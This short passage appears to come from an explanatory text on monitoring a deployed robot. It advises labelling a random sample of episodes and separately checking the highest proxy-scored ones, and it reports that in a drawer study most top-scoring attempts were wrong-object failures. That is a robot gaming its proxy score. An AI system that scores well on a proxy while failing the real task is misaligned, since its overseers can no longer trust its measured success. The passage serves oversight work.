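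Once the robot is in use, people can label only a fraction of its episodes. They should label a random sample to estimate the failure rates, and separately check the episodes with the highest proxy scores. In Luo's second drawer study, most of the top-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.
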